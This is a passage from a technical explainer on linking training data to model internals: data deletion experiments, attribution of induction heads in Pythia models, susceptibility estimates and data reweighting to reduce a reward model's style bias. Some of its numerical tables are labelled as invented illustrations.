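| Worked examples | 0.0 | −148.0 | 2.64 / 2.43 |
| Primitive facts | 126.0 | −22.0 | 2.14 / 2.16 |
| Code traces | 139.0 | −9.0 | 1.39 / 1.41 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 | −4.3 | 1.21 / 1.23 |
| Web text | 163.0 | +15.0 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

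The model solved nothing without worked examples, even though each block has only a small effect, which may be positive or negative. This is likely because worked examples can largely replace one another. Removing a random 1% of blocks leaves nearly all the worked examples in place, but removing all of them leaves no replacement.

This comparison is an imperfect test of adding scores, though. The scores measure changes in loss over 100 steps, while the effect of the deletions was measured in correct answers after eight passes over the data. Worked examples are also the only family in the test format, so deleting them may have weakened the model's handling of the format as well as its arithmetic. Lee and colleagues treat the two results as different quantities, with scores measuring how strongly blocks disturb the loss and deletions measuring how much the model relies on a family.

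The deletion effects aren't shares of one total either. The falls for the four arithmetic families add up to about 183 problems, more than the 148 the model solved after random removal. Deleting 3,200 blocks of web text removed only a quarter of it and raised the proportion of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, which may explain the gain of 15 problems.

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by the effect of deleting them as by how common they are among the extreme blocks. With four families, this would happen by chance one time in 24. The smaller model showed the same order in a similar experiment, although only the effect of deleting worked examples was clearly distinguishable from that of random removal.

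### Smaller effects on a smaller loss

A total can also change during training. Lee and colleagues measured how much the loss varied across the 48 random removals in each window of the larger model:

| Window | Loss | Standard deviation across removals | Standard deviation / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0.342 | 0.000266 | 0.08% |
| Skill appearing | 0.101 | 0.000227 | 0.22% |
| Skill forming | 0.0067 | 0.0000767 | 1.14% |
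| Skill present | 0.00055 | 0.0000061 | 1.11% |

The standard deviation, which measures the effect of the choice of data, fell by a factor of 44 from the first window to the last, while the loss fell by a factor of about 600. As a share of the remaining loss, the effect therefore grew about fourteenfold, with nearly all of the growth before the last window. A researcher comparing raw effects would conclude that the early blocks mattered most, but would choose the later ones if comparing shares of the remaining loss.

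## Can effects on data, components and training be linked by measurement?

Researchers can relate a document to an attention head without a common score by changing one and measuring the effect on the other. For example, the researcher with the Canberra model could leave out every article about Australian cities, retrain, and then zero the head in the new model. If zeroing it lowers the margin by 0.6 logits in the original model but only 0.2 in the new one, removing the articles has cut the head's effect by 0.4 logits. The two numbers can be compared directly because they come from the same ablation and readout.

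### Tracing an attention head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, back to training data. If a text contains "Canberra Times" and later "Canberra" again, an induction head makes "Times" more likely to come next. The method has three steps:

1. **Find the head and the period when it forms.** The researchers show the model short random sequences of tokens, each repeated once. They measure how much attention the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. This is the prefix-matching score, and the period of interest is when it rises sharply.
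2. **Score the training samples.** Chen and colleagues use an influence function, but replace the loss on a query with a probe, which is how much the head's output directly adds to the logits of the tokens it should copy.
3. **Retrain.** They remove or repeat the highest-scoring samples and compare the result with removing or repeating random ones.

The score in the second step has the usual form, except that its gradients and Hessian cover only the head's own weights. A positive score predicts that giving the sample more weight would strengthen the head's copying. The formula leaves out indirect effects, such as when a sample improves an earlier head that the induction head depends on.

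Chen and colleagues applied this to four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored every sample in the chosen period, between 819,200 and 1,228,800 per model, and selected about 10% of them (12% when repeating samples in the largest model). To remove a sample, they left it in its batch but ignored its gradient. They retrained the models with Pythia's original settings, data order and random seeds.

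Removing the high-influence samples delayed or weakened the induction head, and repeating them made it form earlier. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. Many of the top samples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX or meaningless strings, so as a stricter control, the researchers inserted other samples with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences, matched for factors such as subject area. These strengthened the head less than the high-influence samples did, so simple repetition can't explain the whole effect.

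The researchers also had a language model extract patterns from the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text during training raised the prefix-matching score in all four models:

| Model size (parameters) | Synthetic samples added | Score with ordinary training | Score with synthetic text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
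| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These scores come from the end of the period studied. After longer training, models reached similar scores whether the high-influence samples had been removed or repeated. The head kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the period. The selected data therefore mainly affected how quickly the head formed, and a much later measurement might show almost no effect.

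Another experiment linked the data to training steps. Chen and colleagues replaced the high-influence samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the head was forming, with high-influence samples from earlier or later steps. All these replacements worked better than random ones. High-influence samples were also spread evenly over the period, so a special batch at that moment probably didn't cause the head's sudden appearance. The researchers suggest that the head forms once the model has seen enough suitable text, and that high-influence samples make it form sooner.

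### When two changes have the same cause

Researchers have long suspected that induction heads support in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. Chen and colleagues measured this ability as the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a passage minus the loss on the 500th token. Removing the high-influence samples weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and repeating the samples strengthened both. The paper plots the changes in in-context learning but doesn't summarize their size in a single number.

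The lay summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* says induction circuits are "directly responsible" for the model's ability to learn from examples. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the same data could have affected the circuits and the ability separately. Repetitive text might teach an induction head to copy and also teach other parts of the network to recognise tables, lists and code. Removing the text would then weaken in-context learning even if the head contributed nothing to it.

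Ablation experiments provide separate evidence that induction heads matter. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating these heads made models worse at learning from examples in a prompt. They also zero-ablated the head in their smallest model on an artificial copying task, and found that its contribution rose and fell with its prefix-matching score. But these ablations don't show how much of the data's effect on in-context learning passes through the head. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible, and describe their method as an approximation rather than "a complete causal mediation analysis".

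### Restoring the head without the data

A mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between. Here the cause is the training data, the effect is on in-context learning, and the possible mediator is the head. Chen and colleagues didn't run such a test, but one could work as follows:

1. Train one model without the high-influence samples and another without the same number of random samples, starting from the same checkpoint with the same seed and data order.
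2. Measure in-context learning in both models. The gap between them is the data's effect.
3. In the model without the high-influence samples, make the induction heads behave as they do in the other model, and measure again.
4. Do the same with an equal number of unrelated heads as a control.

The researcher could restore a head's behaviour by forcing it to attend to the same positions as in the comparison model, or by replacing its output with the head's output from that model on the same text. Replacing the output makes sense only if the rest of each network represents information in a similar way, so the two models should share as much of their training as possible.

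The share of the effect that the heads carry is then

share = (score with heads restored − score without the data) / (score after random removal − score without the data)

The invented results below show how to read the test. The score is the fall in loss that the model gains from context.

| Model | In-context learning score |
|---|---|
| Random samples removed | 0.40 |
| High-influence samples removed | 0.28 |
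| High-influence samples removed, induction heads restored | 0.34 |
| High-influence samples removed, unrelated heads restored | 0.29 |
| Random samples removed, induction heads weakened to match | 0.37 |

Removing the high-influence samples worsens performance by 0.12, and restoring the induction heads recovers half of that (0.06). Restoring unrelated heads recovers only 0.01, so most of the recovery is specific to induction heads.

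The last row tests the opposite direction by giving the induction heads in the comparison model the weaker behaviour they have without the data. The score falls by only 0.03, a quarter of the data's effect. As with activation patching, the two directions can give different results, so a researcher should report both.

The choice of heads also matters. In the 160-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads grew stronger. Restoring only the original head could miss part of the effect, so restoring all the induction heads together would be better. The researcher could also repeat the test at several checkpoints to find when in training the heads begin to carry the effect.

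This share has a clearer meaning than a head's Shapley share compared with a document's, because its numerator and denominator are both changes in in-context learning, and the denominator is the effect of one particular removal of data. The shares may still overlap when heads can replace one another.

### Susceptibilities

Retraining a model for every combination of data source and head would take too much compute. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the links between data sources and heads from a single trained model. The method assigns each component a number, called its observable, and measures how that number responds to a small shift in the training distribution. This response is the component's susceptibility to that shift.

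For an attention head, the observable is the rise in the model's loss as the head's weights move away from their trained values while all other weights stay fixed. Its average depends on how far the head's weights can vary. Baker and colleagues define that range with a local posterior, a probability distribution over weights near the trained ones:

probability of weights *w* ∝ exp(−*n*β × training loss at *w* − (γ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights)

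Here *n* is the number of training examples, β controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and γ controls how close it stays to the trained weights.

Suppose a share *h* of the training distribution shifts to a new source, such as legal text. For each setting of the weights, let Δ*L* be the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. The shift multiplies that setting's probability by exp(−*n*β*h*Δ*L*), up to a normalizing constant. Weights that do relatively badly on legal text become less probable, so if the observable tends to be high at those weights, its average falls.

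A small example with four possible settings, *n*β = 1 and *h* = 0.1 shows the calculation:

| Setting | Observable | Δ*L* | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 25% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% | 24.7% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 25% | 24.3% |

The average observable falls from 0.25 to about 0.2475. The covariance between the observable and Δ*L* is 0.025, and multiplying it by −0.1 gives the same fall of 0.0025. In general,

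susceptibility = (1/*n*β) × rate of change of the average observable at *h* = 0 = −covariance(observable, Δ*L*)

The covariance uses only the original distribution, so no retraining is necessary. The researchers sample nearby weights by running gradient descent with added random noise, record the observable and Δ*L* at each sample, and calculate their covariance. They can do the same for a single token in its context. Averaging the per-token values over a source's tokens gives the head's susceptibility to the whole source.

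Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation effects in a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. A head's susceptibilities measure how the range of good weights for that head would change with the training data. They had very little correlation with the change in the trained model's loss when the researchers ablated the head, so a head's ablation effect can't stand in for its response to data.

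### Which comparisons depend on the units

Suppose a researcher measures the responses of two heads to shifting the same share of the training distribution towards code or legal text. The numbers are invented:

| | Code | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 2 |
| Head B | 3 | 6 |

Head A responds more strongly to code than head B does. If the researcher measures head A's observable in units twice as large, the values in its row halve to 2 and 1, and head B then has the larger measured response to code. But head A still responds twice as strongly to code as to legal text. Rescaling one head's observable can change comparisons between heads, but not comparisons between data sources for the same head.

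Comparisons between data sources also need a common unit, which here is the share of the training distribution that the researcher shifts. If the researcher shifted three times as large a share towards legal text, head A would respond more to legal text than to code.

Head A's response to code is 2 times its response to legal text, while for head B the ratio is 0.5. The first ratio remains four times the second whatever positive units the researcher uses for each head and source. Head A is therefore more responsive to code, relative to legal text, than head B is, but we can't say which head responds more overall without choosing units.

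Baker and colleagues remove the units by standardising each head's values. In the example, head A's values become 1 and −1, and head B's become −1 and 1. The standardised values show that the heads have opposite patterns of response, but not how strongly each head responds.

Standardising affects what researchers can see in real models too. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) applied principal component analysis, which ranks patterns by how much of the variance they explain, to their standardised tables. In each layer, the first pattern explained more than 95% of the variance and the second less than 2%. Wang and Murfet report that the second pattern separates the induction heads, and the earlier heads that work with them, from the rest, and that this separation is less clear without standardising.

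### Working backwards from a head to the data

*Patterning* uses the same table in reverse. Wang and Murfet start with a change they want inside the model and calculate which change in the training data should produce it:

change in observables = table of susceptibilities × change in data

change in data = pseudo-inverse of the table × desired change in observables

If several changes in the data would work, the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If none would work exactly, it gives one that comes as close as possible.

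In the example above, suppose the researcher wants to raise head A's observable by 1 and leave head B's unchanged. If *x* is the shift towards code and *y* the shift towards legal text, then

4*x* + 2*y* = 1

3*x* + 6*y* = 0

The solution is *x* = 1/3 and *y* = −1/6, so the researcher should add code and remove legal text. Measuring head A in larger units wouldn't change this answer, provided the researcher converts the target to the same units. But if the ratio of code's effect to legal text's effect were the same for both heads, no mixture of the two sources could change one head alone.

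Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction heads in the same 3-million-parameter model. They identified tokens strongly associated with these heads and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during retraining, with four models for each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and gave them higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

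Chen and colleagues only delayed the heads' formation by removing data, but they removed about 10% of samples from a limited period of training. Wang and Murfet removed the relevant tokens throughout training, which left the model far fewer opportunities to learn the pattern later. Their intervention also had side effects, such as changing how heads responded to numbers and word endings. They compared the results with ordinary training rather than with random reweighting of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much effect any similar reweighting would have had.

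### Choosing between two rules

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two rules a model learned. The model had to judge whether a sequence of parentheses was correct. It could check that every parenthesis closed properly, or check only that there were as many opening as closing ones. The training data contained no sequences for which the two rules give different answers, such as "))((", so a model could get every training example right with either rule.

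Wang and Murfet predicted which of two rules a model would learn from each rule's local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost as well. In Bayesian theory, if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient becomes more probable as the data grows. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They then generated more examples of each type and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

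| Training data | Average accuracy on sequences where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More sequences that are almost properly nested | 0.004 |
| More sequences with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means a model learned proper nesting, and one near 0 means it only counted. Both changes moved the results in the intended direction, and the first eliminated proper nesting.

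The second change succeeded, but not for the predicted reason. The added sequences should have raised the coefficient for counting, but they lowered the coefficients of models using either rule, and lowered them most for proper nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a calculation based on very small shifts. A successful retraining therefore doesn't confirm the predicted link between the data and the inside of the model, which researchers have to measure as well.

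### Correcting a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones, but these scores often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The observables were losses on three parts of a benchmark rather than properties of heads, so the experiment linked training data to behaviour without identifying a component in between.

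Each benchmark question pairs a right answer with a wrong one. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the right one in the easy part and the wrong one in the hard part. The researchers aimed to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, so that the model would rely less on style. They calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model with five seeds.

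Accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, and accuracy on a separate benchmark by 1.4 points. The researchers had consulted both benchmarks when choosing their settings, so neither was a fully independent test. Weighting the pairs by length alone performed far worse, which suggests that the susceptibilities contained information beyond the obvious bias.

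The weights also helped to explain a failure. Accuracy fell by 44.1 points on the easy part of the safe questions, which a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 across all pairs. When they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the improvement on the hard part remained. This is stronger evidence than the weights alone, because it tests a specific explanation by changing how the data were weighted.

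A target with 15 observables instead of three nearly eliminated this failure. It raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points but lowered accuracy on the separate benchmark by 4.3 points. The weights from the three-observable target also raised hard accuracy on related models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, by 16.0 and 13.6 points. On a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Reusing weights matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

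### A posterior response is not a training run

Truong points out that a susceptibility describes an average over a local posterior, not what a network does when training continues. Training follows one path through the weights, with a particular optimiser and data order, and may leave the region the posterior covers. The susceptibility framework also doesn't test whether a response would be the same under different later batches. In Truong's experiment, checkpoint responses became less reproducible as training continued.

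The gap is especially wide in the induction-head experiment, where Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities around a finished model and then used them to change training from the beginning. Ordinary training may find the solutions the posterior favours, but they acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis with some support. Wang and colleagues add that their sampling method has errors that theory doesn't yet control well.

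The retraining results partly answer this objection, since the calculated changes in data usually moved the models in the intended direction. They give much less support to the predicted sizes of the effects. In the reward-model experiment, the predicted changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves, far too large for a calculation that should be accurate only for very small shifts. Wang and colleagues therefore use the susceptibilities to choose the direction of the change in data, and find its strength by trial and error.

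A direct test would start from one checkpoint and continue training with several small shifts in the training data towards one source. The researcher would pair and repeat the runs as Truong did, and measure the head's observable after each run. If the observable changes in proportion to the shift, the researcher can compare the slope with the susceptibility. Random shifts of the same size would serve as a control.
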